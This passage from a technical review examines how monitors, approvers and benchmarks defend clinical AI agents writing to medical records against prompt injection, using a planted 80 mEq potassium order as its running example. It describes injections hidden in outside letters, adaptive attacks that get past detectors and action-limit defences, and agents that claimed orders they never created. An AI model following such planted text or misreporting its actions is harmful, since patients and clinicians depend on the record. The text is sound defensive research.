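The researchers tested Kairos on AgentDojo's everyday tasks with GPT-4.1 as both agent and approver. They also tested a strict version that refused everything the monitor would otherwise have deferred.

| Setup | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |
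| Kairos, refusing everything uncertain | No measurable change from Kairos | 42.7% | 34.7% |

The lead of 85.1% over 82.7% is about two tasks in 97, and the researchers ran each setup only once, so it could be chance. The gap between 85.1% and 42.7% is too large to be chance. Half of the useful work depended on actions that the fixed policy couldn't approve, and letting a model judge those actions recovered that work without a measurable loss of security.

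The policy released 83% of actions without the approver's judgement in ordinary runs, and 72% in runs with an attack. In the ordinary runs, the approver refused only one of the actions it received.

The method worked less well on open-ended tasks. On AgentDyn, Kairos allowed 1.7% of attacks to succeed, compared with 37.8% for an undefended agent. But it completed 37.1% of tasks under attack, compared with 55.5% for the undefended agent. Later steps often needed the result of a held action. Tasks that continued past one held action kept 90% of their completion rate, and tasks that continued past two or more kept 62%.

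An attacker who rewrote each injection over six rounds succeeded in 8.8% of cases, compared with 52.4% without a defence. The remaining successes came from tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document, because the approver then treated the document's instructions as the user's own. A clinician who asks an agent to arrange the tests listed in a discharge letter gives it the same kind of task.

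*Kairos* tested these decisions on simulated tools, with an adapter instead of the isolated machine the researchers designed the system for. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well staging would work on real stored data. None of the tasks involved a medical record.

### Why a medical record is harder to stage

Kairos needs few computing resources to copy a folder of files. It leaves the original unchanged, stores the agent's edits in a separate layer, and shows the agent the two combined. If the approver refuses the edits, Kairos deletes the layer.

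A FHIR server's ordinary create command has no staging layer where a write can wait for approval. When the agent sends a POST for a medication order, the server stores the order in the live record, where the pharmacy's software can find it immediately. The monitor could hold the POST in a queue instead, but the agent's next search would omit the order, and the agent might place it again. To prevent this, the monitor would have to add the held order to the search results, so it would need to reproduce the server's search rules.

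The live record can also change while a write waits for approval. Another clinician might order potassium while the agent's order is in the queue, so the monitor must repeat its checks just before releasing the agent's order, as Gerlach and Fischer's gateway does for ventilator settings.

FHIR has a simpler alternative, a "draft" status for medication orders. The agent could save its proposal in the record as a draft, and a clinician could change the status to "active". But this is safe only if every other program ignores drafts when looking for orders to carry out. A second agent that overlooked the status might report that the patient was already receiving 80 mEq of potassium. Existing rules may also need to change. Mondl and colleagues' policy for MedAgentBench requires every medication order to be "active", so it would block every draft.

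Doses are also hard for Kairos to trace. Its policy counts a value as trusted only if the same value, ignoring capitals and spaces, has already come from a trusted source. This works well for an email address, which the agent copies, but the correct dose of 30 mEq is calculated and may appear nowhere in the chart. If the policy listed the dose as a steering value, the monitor would defer the correct order.

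The monitor could even release the planted dose of 80 mEq without asking the approver. Suppose the laboratory feed is a trusted source and contains a creatinine of 80 µmol/L. FHIR stores the number and the unit in separate fields, so a program that compared only the numbers would match the dose to the creatinine and treat it as trusted. The clinician's dose formula avoids both mistakes because it checks what the number should be, whatever its source.

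### Approving the exact request

An approval can fail even if the approver makes the right decision. Dongol uses two versions of an agent to show how. Each version reads an email and sends a reply after its user, Alice, approves the reply.

In the version called Tool Approval, Alice's approval permits the next message, whatever it contains. The email contains an instruction to send her private data to the attacker, and the model follows it just after she approves the reply. The monitor counts her approval toward this message and lets it through. When the agent then tries to send Alice's reply, the monitor blocks it because the approval has been used.

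In Call Approval, Alice approves one message with its exact contents. The monitor blocks the injected message carrying the private data and later allows the reply. The injected message can pass only if it is identical to the reply. The attacker would then receive the approved text one step early and, if they could measure that timing, might learn that the private data matched the reply.

Dongol's verdicts concern leaks, but the same mistake can put a wrong order in a chart. If a clinician approves "one potassium order", an injected order for 80 mEq can use up the approval, just as it could use up a limit of one order per run. If the clinician approves "30 mEq of oral potassium for this patient, once", the monitor refuses the 80 mEq order and allows the 30 mEq one. An injected order identical to the approved one would do no harm, because it would use up the approval and the patient would still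 get one dose.

Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, propose a way to enforce this with hashes. A hash is a short code that software computes from a piece of data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different code. Their design works as follows:

1. The agent receives a read-only snapshot of the chart data it needs. Its proposal includes a hash of that snapshot.
2. Fixed rules check the agent's permissions, the evidence, the hospital's policies, whether the proposal is complete, and who has to sign.
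3. Software turns an accepted proposal into the final request. The checking component then signs the request's hash, together with the versions of the policies it used.
4. The program that connects to the record sends only requests whose hashes have this authorisation.

High-risk orders stay drafts until an authorised clinician signs them. If the agent changed the dose from 30 to 80 after approval, the order's hash would no longer match the approved version's, and the order would not go out.

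The software can use the snapshot's hash to detect that the chart has changed since the proposal, for instance if a new potassium result of 4.1 shows that the patient no longer needs the drug.

A matching hash proves only that the record received what the software submitted for approval. The clinician must also see that request. If the screen showed only the agent's summary, "potassium replaced per protocol", a clinician could approve 80 mEq without knowing it. The hospital's software should build the approval screen from the patient, drug, dose and unit in the final request, never from the agent's description.

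Wu and colleagues tested their checks by inserting five kinds of fault, such as an out-of-date snapshot or an invented policy number. The checks caught 91.1% of 1,000 faults in proposals for synthetic patients and 87.4% of 500 in proposals based on de-identified hospital records. For synthetic patients, they caught 99% to 100% of each kind except missing prerequisites, where they caught only 56.5%. That rate was lower because some original proposals already lacked required paperwork, and a fault counted as caught only if the original had passed the check.

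Wu and colleagues derived the faults from the rules that were supposed to catch them, so mistakes in real use may be harder to detect. None of the proposals reached approval, partly because of missing forms, so we can't tell from these tests how much legitimate work would get through. They haven't built the connection that would write to a commercial record, and they note that vendors tightly restrict such access. The checks typically took about a tenth of a second in a process of roughly 25 seconds.

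### A language model as the approver

A model could review every held write immediately, at any hour. Ghafouri tested how well six openly available models do this by asking them to judge MedAgentBench runs. She started with 193 correct runs and made 416 faulty copies, each with one error from the taxonomy described earlier, such as a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory check.

A judge that flags everything would catch every fault and be useless. Ghafouri therefore scored each judge by

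Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged.

A judge that flags everything scores 0, and a perfect judge scores 1. The table shows the six judges' average score when they were told to examine each step.

| What the judge saw | Δ, faults that left the final answer unchanged | Δ, faults that changed it | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
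| Also the agent's tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the record's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

The judges needed the data in the record. Without it, they could see that the agent had ordered 30 mEq, but not that the potassium was 3.2. Seeing the agent's reasoning didn't help them overall, and it made them worse at noticing when the agent had misquoted a value. An approver should probably see the evidence without the agent's argument for the order.

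The next table shows the share of faults that each judge caught when given all of this information, and the share that Ghafouri's rule-based checker caught.

| Fault | Average judge | Majority of six judges | Rule-based checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose size | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Unit swap | 99% | 100% | 30% |
| Ignored result | 78% | 85% | 100% |
| Skipped check | 95% | 95% | 100% |
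| Misquoted value | 49% | 35% | 70% |
| False completion | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Wrong code | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| All faults | 84% | 87% | 71% |

The judges and the checker missed different errors, so together they caught 97%. The checker had no rule for detecting a valid code for the wrong drug or test, but the judges usually caught the mismatch. The judges were weaker at detecting when an agent had ignored a result. They also passed some errors they had identified. In 9 of 40 "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri reviewed, the judge's explanation included the contradiction between the reported value and the record.

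Adding more judges helped little, because they tended to miss the same faults. The best single judges scored 0.81 overall, and all six together scored about 0.85. For misquoted values, the majority vote did worse than the average single judge. MedGemma, the only judge tuned on medical text, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five missed none.

A larger share of warnings are false alarms when errors are rare. Ghafouri estimates that only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct if 1% of runs contained a fault, rising to 63% if 5% did. The combined figure of 97% also doesn't account for false alarms from the checker. Ghafouri kept only those correct runs that the checker had passed, so the checker couldn't raise a false alarm on any of them, though it might on a hospital's legitimate orders.

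These faults were also plain mistakes, and none came with text written to influence the judge. The attacks that still succeeded against Kairos show that text in a document can cause a model to release an action. As with a model gatekeeper, a hospital can limit this danger by allowing the model to refuse a held order or send it to a clinician, but never to release it.

### A clinician as the approver

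Unlike a rule or a model that reads only the chart, a clinician can question the patient, or may know that the patient stopped a drug last week. The clinician also has the authority to sign.

Wu and colleagues point out that human review depends on the reviewer's attention, often leaves no record of the reasons, and is prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept what software proposes. In the ordinary runs of Kairos, the approver had reason to refuse almost none of the requests. A clinician in that position might soon approve drafts without reading them closely, including the planted order for 80 mEq.

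The number of writes that wait for approval also matters. If an agent on a busy ward proposed 200 writes a day and fixed rules settled 83% of them, as in Kairos's ordinary runs, 34 would wait for a person instead of all 200. Unreliable warnings add to the burden. Muhammad Siddiqui, chief information officer of Reid Health in Indiana, told Becker's Hospital Review that clinicians quickly disengage from tools that seem unreliable or create rework.

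Neither Ghafouri nor Wu and colleagues measured how many faulty drafts clinicians catch, so their results can't show whether a clinician would be better at this than a model. Wu and colleagues propose a trial at Duke Health in which hospital units would switch to their system at random times. A person would have to approve every action that affects anyone outside the unit, and the researchers would count near-misses and unsafe actions the system stopped.

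A hospital could also use Ghafouri's method on its own staff. It could mix known errors with correct drafts in a practice queue, then measure how many errors reviewers miss and how many correct drafts they reject. Wu and colleagues' system raises an alarm if its automatic checks start approving everything the agent proposes. A hospital could watch for the same pattern in clinicians' approvals, although a very high approval rate might also mean the drafts are good.

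The following division of work is a suggestion, not a finding from these studies.

| Write | Approver | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up appointment within a permitted period | Code | The limits are clear and staff can usually rebook |
| Potassium dose under the hospital's formula | Code checks the dose, then a clinician signs | The formula fixes the dose, but a patient may have a reason not to receive it |
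| New drug or dose from an outside letter | The treating clinician, with a pharmacist's check | Someone has to judge whether the letter is right for this patient |
| New allergy from an outside letter | Code may add it as unconfirmed, and a clinician confirms it | Waiting could expose the patient to the drug |
| Removal of an allergy | A clinician with evidence from outside the letter | No later warning would reveal the mistake |

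Wu and colleagues would similarly let software act without a person's approval only on defined, low-risk administrative tasks. They would withdraw that permission automatically if errors or delays increased.

Every held write also needs a deadline, since an order nobody reviews can harm the patient as much as one the monitor wrongly refuses. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the system alerts a case manager if a nursing facility hasn't acknowledged a referral after four hours. Similarly, when the deadline for a held write passes, the software should ask someone else to decide, such as another clinician for a potassium order. If it released the order automatically, an attacker could get a harmful order through by waiting.

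### When the server's reply never arrives

An approved write can still go wrong on its way to the record. If the order for 30 mEq of potassium times out, the agent can't tell whether the server never stored it or stored it and lost only the reply. Resending an order that was stored could double the dose, and giving up on one that wasn't would leave the patient without potassium.

In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) created both situations on a version of MedAgentBench that saves the agent's writes. They also built MedGuard, a program that sits between the agent and its tools. Before a write, MedGuard searches the record for equivalent entries. After a timeout, it searches again and compares the two lists to try to determine what happened.

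| New matching entries | What MedGuard does |
|---|---|
| One | Treats the write as successful and doesn't resend it |
| None | Sends the write once more |
| Several, or the search fails | Leaves the outcome unresolved |

Zhan and colleagues tested nine setups of small open models on 60 cases each where the server had stored the entry before the timeout. With Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode, an automatic retry created duplicates in 51 of the 60 cases. The agent created five duplicates without any special handling and none with MedGuard. With MedGuard, none of the nine setups created duplicates in these cases, although some weak models also created none without it because they rarely completed the task.

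MedGuard also repairs faulty reads, such as a response that contains another patient's results. Across all the faults tested, agents without it failed 32.2% to 67.8% of the time on tasks they could do when the tools worked. MedGuard raised the share of these tasks agents completed correctly, with no forbidden change to the record, by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points.

However, a higher completion rate didn't always mean a safer record. In 202 tests that required a write, the number that ended with a forbidden change fell from 67 to 5 for Gemma-3-12B but rose from 125 to 174 for Llama-3.1-8B. MedGuard checks whether a write took effect, not whether the agent should have made it, so it has to be used with the monitor's other rules.

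MedGuard also depends on new entries being visible at once and on nobody else writing to the same chart. When Zhan and colleagues hid a stored entry from the next search, all four models in that test failed all 60 cases. When another program added a matching entry at the same time, GPT-OSS-20B succeeded 60 times out of 120 with MedGuard, compared with 3 without it. Both problems can occur in a hospital, where several people use the same chart and a busy system may be slow to update its search index.

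A more reliable method would give each approved write a unique number and let the server check it. With FHIR's conditional create, the program tells the server to create the order only if no existing entry has that number. The program must use the same number for every retry, so that the server doesn't add a second order if the first attempt succeeded. Not every server supports this command. A hospital that can't use it should send an unresolved timeout to a person, who can look at the chart before anyone orders again.

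The error message also affects what the agent does next. On one set of tasks, MedGuard replaced the server's detailed errors with a general statement that verification had failed. The model Qwen3.5-9B then repeated the same invalid requests, and its successes fell from 481 to 297 out of 732. Its forbidden changes fell from 12 to zero in the 435 tests that required a write, but partly because it wrote less. A hospital that replaces error messages with fixed codes to keep out injected text therefore needs codes specific enough to show the agent what to correct.

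### After a wrong write takes effect

Correcting a live order changes only what people and software read afterward. If a clinician cancels the planted order for 80 mEq after a nurse has given the dose, the chart will be right, but the clinician will still have to assess and perhaps treat the patient.

Other entries leave different consequences.

| Wrong write | Correction in the record | What may remain |
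|---|---|---|
| Medication order | Cancel it | Doses that the patient has already taken |
| Deleted allergy | Restore it | Prescriptions that the allergy checker passed in the meantime |
| Referral to another clinic | Withdraw it | Patient details that the clinic has received |
| Message to a patient | Send a correction | Anything the patient did after reading the first message |
| False test result | Mark it as entered in error | Doses and notes based on the result |

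A hospital could let staff undo an agent's writes for ten minutes, but this helps only if nobody can act on them during that time. If the pharmacy's software receives an order within seconds, a pharmacist may start to prepare it while the clinician can still click undo. To be able to discard the order completely, the hospital has to hold it before it reaches the pharmacy.

Wu and colleagues require each action to have a reversal plan before it goes ahead. For a medication order, the plan could be for the software to cancel any doses not yet given, alert the pharmacist and the nurse, and ask a clinician to check the patient. Their system also logs the data, checks and approval behind each action, so staff can find out why the action was allowed. Each log entry contains a hash of the previous one, which makes later tampering easier to detect.

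Staff may not find everything that came from the original order by checking its log. If a second agent has read the 80 mEq order and copied the dose into a care plan, cancelling the order won't change the plan. Staff can find the copy only if the software recorded where the second agent got the dose. Until they correct the plan, another clinician may read it and order 80 mEq again.

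## Have these limits been tested hard enough?

Most published attack success rates for permissions, fixed plans and integrity labels come from AgentDojo's everyday tasks. Most of those tests used planted text that predated the defence. A hospital instead needs to know how often an attacker would succeed after studying the hospital's own defence.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

In a fixed test, researchers replay the same planted text against every defence. This makes defences easy to compare, but a defence can score well just by recognising familiar wording, and an attacker who knows that will use different wording.

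Let *s(a)* be the share of attempts in which attack *a* succeeds against some defence. A fixed test measures *s(a₀)* for one published attack *a₀*. A determined attacker looks for the best attack in the set *A* of everything they could send, and

*s(a₀)* ≤ max *s(a)* over all *a* in *A*.

Even if the tested attacks rarely succeed, a stronger attack may succeed often. In an adaptive test, researchers search for better attacks against the particular defence. This also gives only a lower bound on how often an attack can succeed, since a more skilled attacker may find one the researchers missed.

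Narisetty and colleagues cite a study of twelve defences that work inside the model or on its input. Most had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test on ten defences. Their adaptive attacker didn't know which defence the agent had and learned only whether its attempts succeeded. The table gives some of the results on AgentDojo with the model GPT-4o-mini.

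| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Detects injections | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Detects injections | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Removes injections | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits actions, with a model judging some instructions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

A low attack success rate may also have little to do with the defence. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so every defence looked excellent on that model.

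Defences that limit actions resisted attack better than detectors did. The adaptive attack succeeded in 7.7% of cases against Progent, which checks each tool call against rules written for the task. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five models it also reduced completion of ordinary tasks more than any other defence.

Rewording a letter doesn't help an attacker get past a rule that doesn't use the letter as input, such as the potassium dose formula. Knowing the defence helps an attacker more where a model still takes part, for example by writing the policy or approving a held write, so those parts most need adaptive testing.

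Ma and colleagues also found that the adaptive attack against PIGuard succeeded more often when the user left the choice of action to a document, such as a to-do list or, in a clinic, a discharge letter. It succeeded in 54.2% of those tasks, compared with 17.3% of tasks in which the user specified everything.

Progent and DRIFT kept the rate at or below 11% for every kind of task. But on many of the to-do-list tasks they did this by letting the agent only read, which would also stop it from making the changes the user wanted.

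### The re-test of Progent

Shi and colleagues tested their own system, Progent, on AgentDojo, where it cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%. They also tried adaptive attacks on the model that updates Progent's policy, and these succeeded in roughly 0.5% to 4.2% of cases.

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues repeated the exercise independently. They work at LaunchSafe Research, part of a company that builds security tools for agents on the same principle as Progent, so they have a commercial interest in the approach succeeding. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both to act as the agent and to write Progent's policies. They took the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo applications, paired each task with every attack goal for its application, and ran the study three times. The table shows the average attack success rates.

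| Application | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **Average** | **25.8%** | **4.2%** | **2.6%** |

The adapted attack did worse on average than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues think that the changes they made to get past Progent also made the agent less likely to obey. A real attacker could use whichever attack worked better in each application, which would give an average of (3.7 + 10.8 + 0) ÷ 3 = 4.8%, still far below 25.8%.

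The office tasks don't test Progent, because no attack succeeded there even without it. The model read the planted text and went on answering the user's question. Without those tasks, the average attack success rate would be about 39% with no defence. With Progent, it would be about 6% for the standard attack and 4% for the adapted one.

Progent also made the agent less useful. Under the standard attack, the share of user tasks completed fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

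The study shows that Progent's protection doesn't depend on a strong model writing the policies. Its three runs gave very similar rates, but they all used the same 24 user tasks, so other tasks might give different rates. A weak model can also make a defence look better than it is, because the model may try to follow an attacker's instructions and fail.

Most importantly, one hand-written attack template covers very little of the set *A*. Narisetty and colleagues didn't try attacks optimised with access to the model's internals, or attacks that use only the tools Progent already allows. They describe the work as preliminary, and it has not been peer reviewed. They conclude that the result is consistent with action limits being harder to beat than detectors, but doesn't establish that they are.

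### Tasks that change along the way

AgentDojo is also an easy test of usefulness. According to *AgentDyn*, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after it starts. AgentDyn's 60 tasks, in shopping, software projects and daily life, all require this. Each also contains at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. Combining the tasks with 28 attack goals gives 560 attack cases.

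The researchers tried Progent and CaMeL with four models. "Completed" below means the share of tasks the agent finished when nobody was attacking it.

| Model | Completed, no defence | Completed, Progent | Completed, CaMeL | Attacks, no defence | Attacks, Progent | Attacks, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 6.7% | 0% | 37.8% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 25.0% | 0% | 20.6% | 1.6% | 0% |
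| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 13.3% | 0% | 11.9% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 3.3% | 0% | 11.9% | 0.5% | 0% |

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack. It completed none of AgentDyn's tasks, because it writes its whole program before reading anything and every AgentDyn task depends on something the agent learns later. Its perfect security score on AgentDyn is therefore uninformative, since an agent that did nothing would score the same.

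Progent can update its policy as the agent works, but the model had trouble choosing permissions from a larger set of tools. AgentDyn offers 33 tools per task on average, compared with 20 in AgentDojo, and its tasks take about twice as many steps. Wrong choices accumulated until Progent was blocking almost every useful tool. Some attacks may have failed because of this blocking, not because Progent distinguished them from legitimate work.

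A hospital might do better than these figures suggest. The researchers told every agent to finish without asking the user to confirm anything, but in a hospital a clinician could approve some of the blocked steps. A hospital's agent may also need fewer tools.

AgentDyn is a harder test of usefulness than of security. It uses one fixed attack, which it describes as relatively weak against the newest models. It focuses on older models because developers have probably trained newer ones on the attack's wording. A model can learn to resist a published attack without becoming much harder to attack in other ways, which is another weakness of fixed tests.

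### What the clinical benchmarks can show

None of these tasks involves a medical record. The clinical benchmarks do, but they have no attacker, and they differ in what happens after the agent writes.

Because *MedAgentBench* discards the agent's writes, its grading code inspects the write requests instead. This is enough to test whether an agent proposes the right drug and dose, and whether a monitor catches a mistake visible in a single request.

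MedAgentBench can't test anything that depends on an earlier write. The potassium condition, for example, allows an order only if the record holds no potassium order since the latest result. In MedAgentBench, the agent's orders never appear in the record, so the monitor would allow it to order 30 mEq twice, and the fault would lie with the environment. An agent that searched for its first order and found nothing might even repeat the order for that reason.

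MedAgentBench's main score also counts harmless and dangerous failures the same way. An agent fails the potassium task whether it orders 80 mEq or nothing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model overall in the original tests, succeeded on 54% of the tasks that called for an action, but the score doesn't show how many of its failures would have harmed a patient.

As a partial remedy, Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend giving the agent the reply the real server would have sent. The benchmark's designers avoided real writes because of the slow restart, but a request that the server refuses changes nothing and so doesn't require one. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' 1,000 runs, none of the 251 that passed had sent an order to an address the server would refuse, so false success messages had not inflated those scores.

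PhysicianBench does store what the agent writes, so the agent's later searches can find its earlier orders. Liu and colleagues grade each task through a series of checkpoints, with 670 across all tasks. To check an order, the grading code looks for a stored entry with the expected drug, dose and frequency. GPT-5.5, the best of the 12 models they tested, completed 46% of tasks on a single attempt and 28% on all three attempts.

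Checking the server reveals errors that a reader would miss in the agent's own account of what it did. When GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed to carry out an action, it was usually because they had described the right order in their notes but never created it.

The checkpoints mostly check that expected entries exist. An agent that created the expected statin order and also an unwanted opioid order could still pass, unless a checkpoint happened to cover opioids. The agent has no tool for changing or deleting entries, so the benchmark can't show an allergy being lost from the record. The researchers also remove the server after each task, so a false note saved in one task can't lead to a wrong order in a later one.

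Researchers could adapt PhysicianBench to study attacks, since its records already contain clinical notes where they could place an untrusted letter. They would also need to compare every new entry with a list of acceptable ones. Other environments also save writes. Zhan and colleagues built one from MedAgentBench to study lost replies, and Bellibatlu and colleagues mention FHIR-AgentEval, a clinical test environment whose server researchers can reset between tasks.

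### Deciding which writes count as harmful

To count harmful writes, researchers need a definition of harm that different people would apply in the same way. Many safety benchmarks lack one. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks that test the security or safety of tool-using agents, and checked whether each stated requirements that someone could verify from the agent's actions.

| What the benchmark states | Number | Share |
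|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 49 | 61% |
| A general goal with its key terms undefined | 19 | 24% |
| Requirements that someone could verify | 7 | 9% |
| Unclear from the available information | 5 | 6% |

The first two rows make up 85% of the benchmarks. One general goal reads "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill", without explaining what "unsafe" means. Leaving the rule unstated can also make a benchmark inconsistent. In a test of sales agents, two tasks were almost identically worded questions about whether a potential customer was worth pursuing. To pass, the agent had to refuse one as a breach of privacy and answer the other.

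The classification involved judgement, and the review shows what researchers have chosen to test, which may differ from what companies require. The review does suggest that clear rules are feasible for a medical agent, because all five benchmarks with verifiable rules that apply across tasks tested agents with one kind of job, such as airline bookings. A record agent also has a limited job and a known set of tools. MedAgentBench was not among the 80 because its designers didn't set out to test safety.

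### The missing test

The table compares the main tests. "Saves writes" means that a change the agent makes persists for the rest of the task.

| Test | Medical record | Saves writes | Planted text | Attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| AgentDyn | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| AutoDojo | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MedAgentBench | Yes | No | No | No |
| PhysicianBench | Yes | Yes | No | No |

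The DTap platform, which Chen, Liu and colleagues used to attack agents in simulated medical software, comes close to filling every column. But Ma and colleagues point out that its attacks mainly target the agent and its surrounding software, not the defences a hospital might add.

A suitable test would run on an isolated FHIR server with invented patients. The server would save accepted writes, return real errors for rejected ones, and keep its contents across several sessions so that a second agent could act on what the first one wrote. The charts would contain outside letters, portal messages and copied notes. Most would be genuine, and some tasks would depend on them, so that a defence that ignored every letter would score lower.

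The attacker would control only text that an outsider could realistically write, but would know the monitor's rules, the labels and the approval process. Researchers would let the attacker adapt to each defence separately, and would report how many attempts they allowed. They would run the undefended agent under the same conditions for comparison.

Clinicians would decide in advance which entries count as harmful, perhaps starting from Ghafouri's list of errors. Each defence would then receive two scores:

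harmful-write rate = attacked runs that leave a harmful change in the record ÷ all attacked runs

safe completion rate = ordinary runs that finish the task and leave no harmful change ÷ all ordinary runs

On tasks that require a write, a monitor that refused everything would score 0% on both, so it would not look like a good defence. Researchers should report harmful changes in ordinary runs separately, since those come from the agent's own mistakes. Narisetty and colleagues also propose counting how often a defence asks a person to approve something. Without that count, a defence could score well by passing nearly every decision to a clinician.

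The test would need many runs, because even if 300 attacked runs produced no harmful write, the true rate for attacks of that kind could still be about 1%. It should also include attacks that break no rule, such as planting a dose within the range the monitor allows. Next, Narisetty and colleagues intend to study attacks that stay within the agent's permissions.

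## What harmful writes remain when every rule is obeyed?

A test with an adaptive attacker would still miss some harmful writes, because many need no attacker. An entry can be wrong even when the agent has permission to write it, follows its fixed steps and takes every value from a trusted source. The dose may not suit the patient, or a document may contain a false statement. Code can check little of what free text says, and a monitor can't help by refusing writes when the agent has left out a necessary one. The rules themselves may also be wrong.

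### How often agents fail without an attacker

PhysicianBench contains no planted text, so its failures come from the agents themselves. The table shows Liu and colleagues' results for six of the 12 models they tested. The last four columns divide each model's failed checkpoints by type.

| Model | Tasks completed, one attempt | Completed in all three attempts | Finding data | Reasoning | Acting | Writing notes |
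|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 28% | 10.0% | 42.5% | 19.4% | 28.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 18% | 10.0% | 50.4% | 17.4% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7% | 13% | 10.3% | 46.1% | 20.6% | 23.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.7% | 6% | 12.4% | 58.3% | 15.3% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 3% | 15.2% | 50.1% | 19.7% | 15.0% |
| Grok-4.20 | 5.3% | 1% | 13.6% | 54.4% | 18.7% | 13.4% |

These scores are strict because an agent fails a task if it misses a single checkpoint, and tasks have almost seven on average. If misses were independent, an agent that passed 89% of its checkpoints would complete only about 46% of its tasks. A missed checkpoint doesn't necessarily harm the patient, and models released since these tests may do better.

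Liu and colleagues looked more closely at the failures of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Neither model often reached a plainly wrong conclusion. More often, the agent's approach was broadly right, but it left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. A monitor might have blocked some of the wrong orders, but it couldn't have added a missing warning.

### A permitted dose that is wrong for the patient

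In the potassium case, a result of 3.2 mmol/L gives a dose of 30 mEq, and the order meets every condition in the monitor's rule. But if the patient's kidneys are failing, this correctly calculated dose could be dangerous.

A check on creatinine, the blood measure of kidney function, would catch many of these orders. Let *C* be the latest creatinine result in mg/dL and *C*₀ the one before it. The hospital could add these conditions:

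```
  ∧ C < 1.5  ∧  age(C) ≤ 24 hours
  ∧ C − C₀ < 0.3
```

The limit of 1.5 comes from Houston Methodist's protocol for intravenous potassium, and the other two numbers are illustrative. The last condition matters because creatinine takes time to rise after the kidneys begin to fail. A patient whose creatinine has risen from 0.8 to 1.4 since yesterday is still under 1.5 but may be getting worse quickly.

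The monitor therefore needs two dated creatinine results. It should also check whether the patient is on dialysis or takes another drug that raises potassium. It must not treat a missing result as normal. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends sending a task to a person when missing, contradictory or out-of-date results can't be repaired automatically. Even then, the monitor would miss kidney disease that appears only in an outside letter, unless the program also queries a quarantined model about the letters.

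Some mismatches between a drug and a patient are much harder to put into a rule. In one PhysicianBench task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to review the treatment of a 69-year-old woman with secondary adrenal insufficiency. In this condition, the body makes too little cortisol but still makes aldosterone, a hormone that controls salt. The agent mistook it for the primary form and recommended fludrocortisone, which replaces aldosterone. Liu and colleagues note that she didn't need the drug and that it can cause high blood pressure, low potassium and fluid overload.

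An order for an ordinary dose of fludrocortisone would have listed the right patient and a valid drug. A rule that matched drugs to diagnoses might not have stopped it, because the diagnosis code in her chart was "adrenal insufficiency, unspecified". A specialist could write a rule that checks the patient's aldosterone first, but someone would have to foresee this mistake. For most such orders, the best remedy is approval by a clinician who can see the evidence for the diagnosis.

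### A false statement in a document

Suppose an outside letter reports that a patient stopped taking apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, but the letter's author had confused it with another drug. A fixed program uses a quarantined model to extract the drugs that the letter lists as stopped. The model correctly extracts "apixaban", and the program marks the drug as stopped. If nobody notices the error, the patient could have a stroke.

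The letter contains a mistake but no instruction for a detector to find, and the program takes only the steps in its plan. An integrity label would hold the change for endorsement because the letter came from outside, but it would not hold the change if the same mistake were in a signed note that the hospital treats as trusted.

As with the penicillin allergy, the monitor should check the change against evidence from outside the document, such as the pharmacy's dispensing record. If the patient collected a month's supply of apixaban on 10 March, the monitor should hold the change. The letter could still be right, since the pharmacy may have sent an automatic refill. Until someone finds out, the agent could leave the drug listed as active and note that the letter reports it as stopped.

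An agent can also introduce a false statement itself. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that one PhysicianBench patient was not taking a proton pump inhibitor, a drug that reduces stomach acid, although the chart listed one. If the hospital treats that note as its own trusted text, the next agent may rely on it. Code could catch this error by comparing the claim with the medication list.

### Free text with nothing to measure

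When an agent saves a note, the monitor can check the patient, the author and the date, but the note's sentences have no type or permitted range to check. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 sets of comments from ten physicians on model-written chart summaries. One summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, as "severe" when it was "moderate". A format check would accept either word, but the wrong one could lead a physician to choose the wrong treatment.

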